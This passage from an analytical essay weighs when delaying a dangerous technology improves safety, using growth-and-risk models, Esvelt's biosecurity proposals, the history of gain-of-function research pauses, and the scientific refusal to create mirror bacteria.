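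The policy requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and that the policy can be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely. In their main precedent, governments began to favour low-emission technologies long after coal and oil were in use everywhere.

### The race between a danger and a defence

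Suppose someone will build a dangerous capability in five years, and researchers working on a defence have a constant 10 per cent chance per year, compounded continuously, of finishing it. The probability that they have not finished after *T* years is e^(−0.1*T*), so the capability arrives undefended with probability e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. Delaying the capability by five years gives the researchers ten years and lowers that probability to e^(−1), or 37 per cent.

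A second five-year delay would lower it to 22 per cent. This improvement is smaller than the first because the defence is more likely to exist already, which would make the extra time unnecessary.

Faster research can shorten the delay needed, but it can't replace the delay entirely. If more money doubled the researchers' rate to 20 per cent a year, the probability that the capability arrives undefended would fall to 37 per cent after five years instead of ten. In the running case, the laboratory can build the capability now, so without a refusal the researchers have no time and more money doesn't help. If the laboratory refuses and the capability arrives ten years later, the probability that it arrives undefended falls from 100 per cent to 37 per cent, or to 14 per cent at the doubled rate.

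A capability that arrives before its defence may never cause a catastrophe, because the defence may still come in time. Suppose the capability has a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year until the defence arrives, and is harmless afterwards. If the laboratory builds it now, and the defence arrives at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or 9.1 per cent. If the laboratory refuses and the capability arrives ten years later, there is only a 37 per cent chance that the defence will still be missing, so the risk of catastrophe falls to 3.3 per cent.

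All these gains depend on the researchers continuing their work. If the refusal holds the defence back by as much as it holds back the danger, the gain disappears. Here are some possibilities for the capability that was due in five years:

| Delay and defence research | Chance that the capability arrives undefended |
|---|---|
| No delay | 61% |
| Five-year delay, research continues at full speed | 37% |
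| Five-year delay, research runs at half speed during the delay | 47% |
| Five-year delay, research stops during the delay | 61% |
| Five-year delay, research runs at half speed for all ten years | 61% |
| Five-year delay, research runs at a third of full speed for all ten years | 72% |

Delay does harm if it slows work on the defence so much that researchers get less done in ten years than they would otherwise have done in five. This could happen if the people working on the defence depended on the dangerous project for funding, equipment or recruits. A laboratory that closes the project and dismisses its safety team may leave the world less prepared for the next developer.

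### Whether the defence can go ahead alone

A delay helps only if the defence is separable from the danger, someone is working on the defence, and it works once built.

Separating defensive technologies from dangerous ones is often difficult because the same research serves both. A city wall protects the people inside it, but it also lets their ruler send the army to attack a neighbour. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses whether to encourage research on copying human brains into computers, which might be a safer route to machine intelligence than designing it from scratch. But a partial understanding of the brain could let someone build a brain-inspired AI before anyone copies a whole brain, so encouraging the safer technology might bring the more dangerous one sooner.

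*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that invention and development were "hardly separable from underlying scientific inquiry", and that prohibiting technology went against the whole ethos of the industrial age. Yet the paper also takes him to think that several years of differential development are feasible, and suggests that those years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world. The two positions are compatible because a finite delay only requires one branch of a science to get ahead of another for a while, even if nobody can keep them apart for ever.

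Some defences cannot be developed until the danger exists, just as researchers cannot start on some vaccines without the pathogen. In such cases, a delay before the danger arrives just postpones both the danger and the defence. Slowing research afterwards is worse, because people live with the danger for longer while they wait for the defence.

Most defences can be developed at least partly before the dangerous technology exists. A government can train emergency workers, build factories and agree who is in charge before it knows exactly what it will face. The laboratory could identify which parts of the defence need a working version of the capability and which need only a description of what it would do. A delay helps with the parts that need only a description, even if it does nothing for the others.

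### Whether anyone uses the time

A constant rate of 10 per cent a year is realistic only if researchers work as hard when the danger is ten years away as when it is imminent. If governments instead pay for a defence only in the last five years before they expect the danger, a five-year delay only postpones the work, and the chance that the danger arrives before the defence stays at 61 per cent.

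A delay also achieves little if hardly anyone is working on the defence. If the defence has a 1 per cent chance of being completed each year, five more years lower the chance that the technology arrives first from 95 to 90 per cent. A laboratory that refuses to develop the technology can redirect to the defence the money it had planned to spend on the capability, along with staff who understand the danger. This could matter more than the refusal itself, but without the refusal the staff might not finish in time.

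The defence may also fail. If it has only an even chance of working, the five-year delay lowers the probability of having no working defence from 80 to 68 per cent, half the original gain. Failures would be less serious if people discovered them early enough to try something else, so some of the delay has to be used for testing.

Suppose a defence takes three years to manufacture and distribute. One invented less than three years before the danger arrives is too late. Without a delay, researchers therefore have only two useful years, and the chance that the defence is not ready is 82 per cent. A five-year delay gives them seven useful years and lowers that chance to 50 per cent. The delay is worth more here than it would be if a defence worked as soon as someone invented it.

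### Predicting what a delay will do

People who want to delay a technology have to predict what will happen without it, and they can be badly wrong. *Safe stasis fallacy* uses the campaign against nuclear power as an example. The campaigners did not explicitly favour coal, but pressure for economic growth continued, so delaying nuclear power led people to burn more coal rather than use less electricity. To the extent that the campaign succeeded, it harmed the environment. The essay takes the term "fallacy" from Lewis Anslow, who criticises the assumption that technological stagnation is safer than acceleration.

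The laboratory faces the same problem, since its customers might turn to something worse and its engineers might leave for a less careful competitor. It should compare the capability with whatever would replace it, rather than with a world in which nothing else changes.

Mistakes of this kind reduce the expected value of a delay but don't necessarily eliminate it. Suppose refusing lowers the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points if the laboratory has understood the situation, and raises it by 6 points if the laboratory has it backwards. If the laboratory is right 70 per cent of the time, refusing lowers the risk by 2.4 points on average. If it is right only half the time, the average effect is zero, and the laboratory gains no safety in return for what it gave up by refusing. The decision to build the capability also relies on a prediction, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour going ahead.

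### Slowing one technology or slowing everything

As described earlier, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in "Existential Risk and Growth" that slowing all technology together often increases the total risk. Their model helps show when this conclusion doesn't apply to a selective delay.

In its simplest form, set out in the December 2024 version, the hazard rate depends only on the overall level of technology. Technology keeps advancing, and the world passes through each level once. Let *δ*(*A*) be the hazard rate at technology level *A*, and *Ȧ* the speed at which technology advances through that level. The cumulative risk is then

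*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*,

and the probability of surviving for ever is e^(−*X*).

Doubling the speed through a dangerous stretch halves the time spent there, and so halves what the stretch adds to cumulative risk. If the stretch has a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year and takes 50 years, the chance of getting through it is 61 per cent. At twice the speed it takes 25 years, and the chance rises to 78 per cent.

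This helps only if the world eventually becomes safe. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed, unless permanently faster growth can make *X* finite. So in this model, faster progress either improves the chance of long-term survival or leaves it unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If the shock were repeated enough times, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

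Faster progress could still be bad for people now alive, because it can raise the hazard rate in the near future even while it improves the long-run odds of survival. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual assumption that people who care most about the distant future should be the most cautious.

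The result applies only if every technology speeds up or slows down by the same amount, so that they all arrive in the same order. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower the risk from pandemics more than changing the speed of all research. They also give an example in which faster progress is disastrous. The hazard rate is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor, which falls as 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time, whatever happens to the technology. If the technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. As in the race, faster progress increases the danger without speeding up the defence.

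Two ten-year delays can therefore have opposite effects. Suppose the present hazard rate is 0.5 per cent a year, and a new capability would raise it to 1 per cent for the next decade. If refusing to develop it keeps the rate at 0.5 per cent for those ten years, and everything then returns to its original schedule, the cumulative risk falls by 0.05. If all progress instead stops for ten years and then resumes where it left off, the world spends ten additional years at 0.5 per cent and still goes through the whole dangerous decade, so the cumulative risk rises by 0.05.

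The laboratory's refusal is closer to the first case if work on defences continues, though a surge of development after the delay could create new dangers.

### Whether richer societies become safer

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide one by adding a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*, where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, and *β* is greater than both *α* and 1. In their simulation *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, so doubling *A* doubles the hazard rate if *x* stays the same, while halving *x* divides it by four. A society that doubled its technology and spent the whole gain on safety would therefore halve its hazard rate while consuming as much as before.

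As in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, risk first rises and then falls as society gets richer. The planner gives up nothing for safety until extra consumption matters less and people have more to lose in a catastrophe. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have described a similar one for pollution.

In this model, the hazard rate falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if doubling people's consumption more than halves the benefit of another dollar. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence supports a fall this steep. If the benefit falls more slowly, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and faster growth can bring it closer.

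Expectations of growth also affect safety. A richer future is worth more, so a planner who expects faster growth will sacrifice more today to protect it. A planner who expects a long slowdown may therefore take less care in the meantime, which is another reason preparation might stall.

The simulation begins in 1949 and puts the present in year 75, with a hazard rate of about 0.1 per cent a year. The rate starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of survival from today onwards is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, while halting all technology for ten years and then resuming would lower it by a little under 0.7 points. Both effects are much smaller than the reduction of nearly 6 points in the race, although both sets of numbers are illustrative. If a selective delay does give a defence time to arrive, some general slowdown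 could be acceptable in return.

In the model, safety policy also includes bans on risky production methods, along with spending on services such as pandemic detection. A laboratory's refusal to develop a technology could count as part of that policy, and if it does, the model gives no general reason to oppose it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their results are not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since faster growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

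A more serious limitation is that the model's planner makes the best possible trade-off between consumption and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that real policy may be far from this, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

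Rivalry between states could be such a failure. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an early draft, one commenter objects that fear of being conquered can lead a country to spend money on war and dangerous technology however much its people consume. The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb fits this objection. The United States was the richest country in the world in 1950, but Truman would not give up the weapon while the Soviet Union might build one.

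Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's earlier model made consumption the source of danger, when most people worry about technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem because more advanced technology raises the hazard rate directly if the planner does nothing. But the condition that *β* is greater than *α* means that better technology always makes a society safer if its consumption stays the same. Someone who fears a technology with no affordable defence would reject that assumption. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* cautions that nobody yet knows how well such abstract models work for existential risk.

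### When development itself is the danger

The laboratory's technology might be most dangerous when someone first develops or tests it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress, *Ȧ*, raised to a power *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, the speed makes no difference to the total risk, and the economist Charles Jones compares this case to Russian roulette. If *ζ* is above 1, slower progress reduces it, as in the earlier example of ten experiments in one year, where *ζ* is 2.

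A good planner can change this result, but only once society has started to give up consumption for safety. Faster progress then lowers the risk as long as *ζ* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), where *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the simulation's values, this raises the limit from 1 to 5. In the simulation, society doesn't start making such sacrifices for about another 25 years, and the limit stays at 1 until then.

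The higher limit also depends on one safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for signs of a pandemic, which costs the same however many biological experiments are under way. Every laboratory, by contrast, needs its own protective equipment. They admit that their formula exaggerates the advantage of running experiments at the same time, and offer it only to show that policy can change the effect of speed.

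In a passage that 2PM quotes from the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if technology is dangerous both to develop and to live with, the growth rate that minimises risk may be both positive and finite.

Suppose the world needs another 100 years at its present speed of development to reach safety. Existing technologies carry a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Development adds 0.4 per cent a year at the present speed, and this added risk is proportional to the square of the speed.

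| Speed of progress | Years until safety | Total hazard rate | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 100 | 0.5% a year | 61% |
| Half speed | 200 | 0.2% a year | 67% |
| Quarter speed | 400 | 0.125% a year | 61% |

Half speed is the safest in this example. Slowing to a quarter would be as risky as keeping the present speed, because the world would spend much longer with the dangerous technologies it already has. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that below the safest speed, going faster both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. If development added only 0.025 per cent of risk a year instead of 0.4, the safest speed would be twice the present one. Nobody has measured either kind of risk well enough to say whether the safest speed is slower or faster than the present one.

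## Delay in biosecurity: pandemic research and mirror life

Some researchers in biosecurity, the protection of people from dangerous pathogens, openly aim for delay. They expect that more people will eventually be able to start a pandemic, and they want to postpone this until defences exist. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for this at length in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022).

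### How identifying a virus spreads the power to misuse it

When Esvelt wrote in November 2022, nobody could identify a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. He thinks this ignorance protected the world. Many biologists had the skills to make viruses, but a terrorist among them would not have known which virus to choose.

Publicly funded projects were trying to identify which animal viruses could cause pandemics, so that health agencies could watch for them. One agency's researchers planned to publish a list ranked by threat. Esvelt argues that such a list would let anyone with the right training kill millions, and he estimates that about 30,000 people with doctorates have that training. His estimate starts from the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates that the United States awarded over twenty years. He assumes that at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields have the same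 skills, and that the United States trains about a third of such scientists worldwide.

Very few of them would want to cause a pandemic. Esvelt's main worry is a small group he calls zealots, who want mass death for its own sake and would not be deterred by any threat of punishment. Most zealots can't do original research, so they depend on discoveries by reputable scientists.

Refusal is more useful here than in the laboratory's case. According to Esvelt, the people most likely to misuse dangerous pandemic knowledge can't produce it, and fewer than a dozen powerful nations have funded the search for it. If those nations stopped, there might be nobody ready to take their place.

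He also estimates that identifying pandemic-capable viruses would kill a hundred people for every one it saved. He believes that nature contains more than a hundred times as many such viruses as there are severe natural pandemics in a typical century, so any one of them has at most about a 1 per cent chance of causing a natural pandemic in the next hundred years, or 0.01 per cent a year. He puts the chance that somebody deliberately releases a published virus at 1 per cent a year. Identifying a virus would therefore create a hundred times as much risk as it removed, even if it allowed people to prevent the virus from ever reaching humans naturally.

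The 1 per cent figure is a guess based on a few historical cases. One is Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist who joined the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and started its biological weapons programme. Another is Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who wrote about the power of biotechnology. Esvelt calls the figure quite conservative, but a few cases can't establish a yearly rate. If the true chance were 0.1 per cent, identification would still cause ten deaths for each one it prevented. At 0.01 per cent, it would cause as many deaths as it prevented.

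The calculation also includes only one benefit, preventing that virus from spreading to humans. Esvelt thinks vaccine and drug research can proceed without the experiments he wants to stop, a point some virologists dispute.

### How Esvelt would buy time

Esvelt's main proposal is a treaty modelled on the nuclear test ban. It would prohibit running a small set of experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic, and publishing their results. Esvelt argues that the treaty could work even if a rogue state ignored it, because such a state could easily fake its results and nobody would believe them until someone else had checked. So he thinks the treaty only has to stop respectable scientists who haven't thought about security.

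He also wants the editors of leading journals to jointly promise never to publish research that someone could use to cause a catastrophe, and to uphold one another's rejections. This would address the unilateralist's curse, since if one journal judged a paper too dangerous, its author couldn't send it to a more optimistic editor. Outside security experts would review research proposals before they were funded.

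Another measure would make institutions liable if their discoveries contributed to a disaster that killed, say, ten million people, even if someone else misused the discoveries, and would require them to buy insurance against this. Insurers would then have to price the risk. A further measure would require all companies that make DNA to order to check whether orders match known hazards. Members of a voluntary association, which supplies about 80 per cent of the world market, already do so. Esvelt estimates that secure and universal checks would reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

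None of these measures has to work perfectly. Esvelt reasons that publishing a second dangerous virus would roughly double the chance of a deliberate pandemic, because a zealot could try both. Withholding the second would therefore be worthwhile even if the first were already public.

In 2013 he thought of a way to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to spread an altered gene through a whole wild species, which could help eradicate malaria but could also damage ecosystems. He told nobody until he was confident that defenders would have the advantage, because the change spreads over many generations, is easy to detect, and can be overwritten by a second alteration. The first laboratory experiment confirmed that overwriting worked, and he says his team reported the result only for that reason.

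Esvelt recommends keeping quiet about a hazard while developing the countermeasure it needs, if nobody has built one yet. If no countermeasure is possible, he thinks researchers should stay silent and look for a safer way to achieve their original aim, so that others have less reason to rediscover the danger.

### What the time is for

Esvelt doubts that vaccines could arrive fast enough. Governments aim to produce a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus's genome. Scientists in South Africa sequenced the Omicron variant of the COVID virus on 11 November 2021, and 100 days later it had infected about a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. A deliberately released virus could spread faster.

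He would use the delay to build three things that don't depend on knowing which virus is coming:

- A warning system would read all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and other places, and look for any sequence that was growing exponentially. He thinks one covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than a billion dollars a year.
- Protective equipment would let essential workers keep food, water, power, health care and policing going during a very deadly pandemic. He estimates that these workers make up about a tenth of the US population.
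- Lamps producing a short-wavelength ultraviolet light would kill viruses in shared rooms without, as far as early studies show, harming people.

The sequencing methods already exist, and the equipment needs design work but probably no scientific breakthrough. The lamps need much more safety research, and Esvelt says the cheaper LED versions must become at least fifty times as efficient to compete. A delay long enough for the sequencing and equipment might be too short for the lamps.

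These defences also have to reach poor countries. Esvelt wants to restrict access to dangerous viruses until reliable ways of containing them are available worldwide, but he admits that adequate defences for everyone are unlikely even in the medium term. If the restrictions failed before then, a country that had prepared would be much safer than its neighbours.

### The ten-year forecast

Esvelt does not expect secrecy to last, because governments can seldom protect even highly classified information forever and biological techniques spread quickly. A typical advance at a leading laboratory takes a year to reach other laboratories and five years to reach undergraduates. After 12 or 13 years, high-school students can reproduce it. From trends like these, he predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause new pandemics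 single-handedly.

The deadline is November 2032, so in October 2026 it is too early to say whether he was right. The forecast was also conditional on current trends continuing, and some have changed. In 2023 the US Agency for International Development closed DEEP VZN, a large programme to find unknown animal viruses, after criticism of this kind. In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for much of the research that makes pathogens more dangerous. But the ban mostly covers changes to pathogens, so it might not apply to a project that only assessed natural viruses.

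Progress on checking DNA orders is less clear. The US government adopted a screening framework for federally funded buyers in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the president ordered in May 2025 that the framework be revised or replaced.

Artificial intelligence could shorten the delay. In 2022 Esvelt wrote that computers couldn't yet predict whether a virus would cause a pandemic, and would struggle to do so without data from the experiments he wanted to ban. If computers become able to do so without that data, stopping the experiments will no longer keep the knowledge from spreading. Matt Field, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's digest *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, finds that many obstacles still face anyone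 trying to make a bioweapon with AI. But one expert he quotes expects the risk to be much greater within a year unless someone intervenes.

### Three pauses in virus research

Virologists and governments have paused research on dangerous viruses three times since 2012. The disputed work is often called gain-of-function research, which in this debate means making a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

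| Research paused | Began | Ended | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmissibility of H5N1 bird flu | January 2012 | January 2013 | 1 year | Work resumed, with new US rules |
| US-funded gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS | October 2014 | December 2017 | 3 years 2 months | Funding resumed, with case-by-case review |
| US-funded dangerous gain-of-function work | May 2025 | Still in force in October 2026 | 17 months so far | Funding ban for some work, review for the rest |

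The first pause was voluntary. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, and many people objected when the teams tried to publish their results. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They wanted time to explain its benefits and safety measures, and for governments and other organisations to discuss what to do.

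The pause lasted a year. The World Health Organization held a meeting on the two studies, and the United States adopted a policy for overseeing research with potential for misuse. The researchers then said they had achieved the aims of the pause in some countries and nearly achieved them in others, and they resumed work wherever governments had decided on the conditions for it. Those who depended on US funding waited for further US rules, which followed within weeks.

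However, both original studies appeared in leading journals during the pause. The researchers had agreed only to stop new experiments, so they could still publish the results they had. If Esvelt is right that the main danger comes from publication, the pause did little to reduce it.

In the summer of 2014, several accidents occurred at US federal laboratories, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to anthrax. That October, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. It wanted time to assess the risks and benefits and write a policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, soon exempted several projects.

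This time the government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to do a long study of the risks and benefits, and its own biosecurity advisers held public meetings and made recommendations. The funding pause ended in December 2017 with a new system for reviewing proposals one at a time. Within about a year, reviewers had approved work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose laboratories went on to do the same general kind of research as before.

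The third pause began on 5 May 2025, when President Trump issued the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order aimed to prevent catastrophes while keeping the country ready for biological threats. According to PolicyRisk, it suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research at least until a revised policy was complete. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) that the order would not impede productive biological research.

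Officials had 120 days to write the policy but took almost fifteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and the government released it eight days later. It prohibits federal funding for research that aims to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven dangerous results, such as a more transmissible pathogen, if the result could significantly harm society. An independent body will review borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

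The suspension continues beyond the policy's release, until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the reviews. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects identified as potentially dangerous remain paused until NIH has set its requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions.

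So a temporary halt has become an indefinite prohibition, at least for the most dangerous work. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of this research, welcomes the change and notes that the prohibition covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. A later administration could still reverse it, and officials must review the policy at least every four years. The prohibition also can't stop work that private or foreign funders pay for. The policy says that ending all such research by American institutions would require new legislation.

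None of the pauses had to last until a particular vaccine or other defence was ready. Officials and scientists used the time mostly to write rules, which can make later research safer but would not help much if a virus escaped. Esvelt's proposal, by contrast, ties the length of the delay to how long it takes to build equipment and warning systems.

### Whether the research is worth its risk

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Tom Inglesby published the best-known estimate of the danger in 2014, in "Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens". From US records, they estimated about two staff infections for every 1,000 years of high-containment laboratory operation. From epidemic models, they estimated a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would set off an outbreak too large to contain. Multiplying these gives a chance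 of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent each year that a laboratory working on a new, transmissible influenza virus starts a pandemic.

They considered pandemics that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Using the 0.1 per cent chance, they calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. At 0.01 per cent, both figures would be a tenth as large.

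Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions made the true risk far smaller. By his calculation, such research would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That figure depends on many separate precautions working as designed. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) observe that accidents happen with some regularity even in high-containment laboratories, because people make mistakes and equipment fails.

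Lipsitch and another epidemiologist, Alison Galvani, argued in the same year that safer research could answer most of the important questions. Scientists could study viruses that already infect people, test parts of a virus that can't spread, or work on vaccines against many strains at once. If these alternatives are nearly as informative, scientists would learn only a little less by stopping the dangerous experiments. In July 2014 Lipsitch and others formed the Cambridge Working Group, which called for scientists to stop creating new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks and benefits.

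A rival group, Scientists for Science, said that researchers could do the work safely and that it was important for understanding disease. Fouchier and Kawaoka had argued that their results would help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in wild bird flu and decide which vaccines to prepare. In their view, a pause leaves people exposed to naturally evolving viruses while scientists learn less about them. Infection Control Today (2026), in its coverage of the new US policy, reports similar claims about vaccines and preparedness, and an objection that existing safeguards support safe science.

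In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson answers that the research has a poor record of prediction. In about 2012, supporters hoped to identify the next pandemic virus, but the next pandemic was COVID-19, which nobody predicted. He also complains that nobody has published a proper comparison of risks and benefits. That is a little unfair, because the Gryphon study quantified many of the risks, though it described the benefits mostly in words.

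Whether a pause would save lives depends heavily on the risk of a laboratory accident, as a rough calculation shows. If a pause stopped work at ten laboratories for three years, it would avoid 30 laboratory-years of research, which would have caused an expected 60,000 to 42 million deaths on Lipsitch and Inglesby's published range. There have been five respiratory pandemics since 1918, or about one every twenty years, so the chance of a natural pandemic starting during the pause is about 14 per cent. If such a pandemic would kill 10 million people, the expected toll is 1.4 million. The paused research would have to prevent about 4 per cent of those deaths to match the low end of the range, and could not match the high end even if it prevented all of them. Fouchier's estimate of the accident risk is so low that almost any benefit from the research would outweigh it.

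The pause saves these lives only if better rules make the postponed experiments safer, reviewers reject some of them, or people have better defences by the time an accident happens.

The 2026 policy makes some concessions to the case for research. It doesn't prohibit the development of vaccines and other medical products, and it allows expedited reviews of up to 30 days during emergencies. Ordinary reviews should take no more than 90 days where practicable, so the lasting delay to a borderline project that wins approval could be a few months.

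### Mirror life

Supporters and opponents of gain-of-function research largely agree about mirror life, which nobody has made yet. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. In all known life, proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA and RNA of right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse the handedness of all these building blocks.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. They included Inglesby, Esvelt, two Nobel laureates, and several researchers who had hoped to make such bacteria themselves. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how enthusiasm for the idea faded once synthetic biologists discussed it with people in other fields.

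Adamala and colleagues fear that the immune systems of humans, animals and plants would often fail to recognise mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not harm mirror bacteria either. The group says it can't rule out a worst case in which these bacteria spread through many ecosystems and lethally infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

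The warning estimates that the capability is at least a decade away. In a 2025 article for Think Global Health, two of the signatories estimate 10 to 30 years. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that creating mirror life is not possible with current technology. It also found that two US government grants in 2019, worth nearly $4 million in total, had already supported the goal.

Esvelt wanted to delay viruses until defences were ready, but Adamala and colleagues doubt that adequate defences against mirror bacteria are possible. Antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deploy them across the world's forests, soils and oceans. More time to develop such defences would therefore not make it safe to create mirror bacteria. The group says that mirror organisms should not be created unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be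 extraordinarily dangerous.

Refusing to develop mirror bacteria is easier now, while no company sells a product that depends on them and no army has them. The expected benefits are also small. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without mirror organisms. Even if scientists developed a safe version, others could copy the method and leave out the safeguards. The Think Global Health article contrasts early action on mirror bacteria with the case of the ozone layer, which governments acted to protect only after chemicals had damaged it.

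The easiest objection is that the danger is hypothetical. Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium in an animal or a forest, and the warning relies on experiments with mirror molecules and on general knowledge of immunity and ecology. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and say most of them were sceptical at first. They invite contrary evidence and propose research on how mirror molecules affect immune systems, which doesn't require making an organism. But it may be hard to show from such research that a whole organism would be safe, so the condition for lifting the halt might never be met.

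A halt could also slow useful science. The signatories support continued work on individual mirror molecules and most research on building ordinary cells from scratch. They would restrict only efforts to create a mirror organism and a few of the major steps towards one. The Think Global Health article concedes that the exact rules, and how anyone would enforce them, remain unclear.

The more freely related research continues, the less a refusal to develop mirror life may delay it. According to BBC Science Focus, some experts worry that someone could eventually combine advances in two separate fields, mirror molecules and synthetic cells. Suppose mirror life is twenty years away, and research done in these fields for other purposes would complete three-quarters of the work. After twenty years, a newcomer who ignored the refusal would have only about five years of work left. Bostrom expects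 neglected technologies to arrive eventually in this way, and this is the main reason to doubt that a scientific consensus alone could prevent mirror life permanently.

Publicizing a threat is itself risky. In a 2022 paper, Esvelt advised scientists who discover an unblockable threat not to disclose it, yet two years later he helped warn the world about mirror bacteria. The difference is probably that nobody can use this warning to do harm soon, whereas a terrorist could use a published virus genome immediately. Secrecy would also have left other researchers working towards mirror life without knowing the danger. *Biological risk from the mirror world* states that the threat is avoidable only if people have common knowledge of it.

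Mirror life is a weak precedent for the laboratory's case because refusing to develop it gives up so little. In a June 2026 paper that Wain-Hobson discusses, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two prominent defenders of gain-of-function research, apply their own test for risky experiments to mirror life. Their criteria are whether the work addresses a significant threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed the risks and benefits, and whether researchers can minimise the risks. They conclude that mirror organisms fail, partly because even a remote chance of escape matters if the consequences could be existential. Wain-Hobson thinks bird-flu experiments fail the same test. Imperiale and Casadevall disagree, so their verdict on mirror life doesn't show that scientists would give up dangerous work they consider valuable.

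### Decisions on mirror life in 2025 and 2026

The refusal has held so far. The two signatories wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. That February, after a meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in calling for mirror life not to be created unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Singapore.

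The US National Academies held a workshop on mirror life at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up after the warning, and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends international guardrails well before anyone can create a mirror organism.

The US policy of July 2026 goes further, listing the creation of mirror organisms in a footnote among the kinds of research that federal agencies may not fund. The government therefore prohibited this funding perhaps ten years or more before anyone could create such an organism, whereas it did not pause funding for gain-of-function work on influenza until nearly three years after the dispute over the H5N1 experiments began.

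The footnote doesn't bind private companies or other governments. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, recommends starting work in parallel on measures that take a long time, such as laws and treaties, and treats countermeasures as a limited fallback. It is still uncertain how long such rules would delay mirror life, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative is asking forecasters how regulation could change the likely routes to it.

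## How long to wait: timing models and proposals for advanced AI

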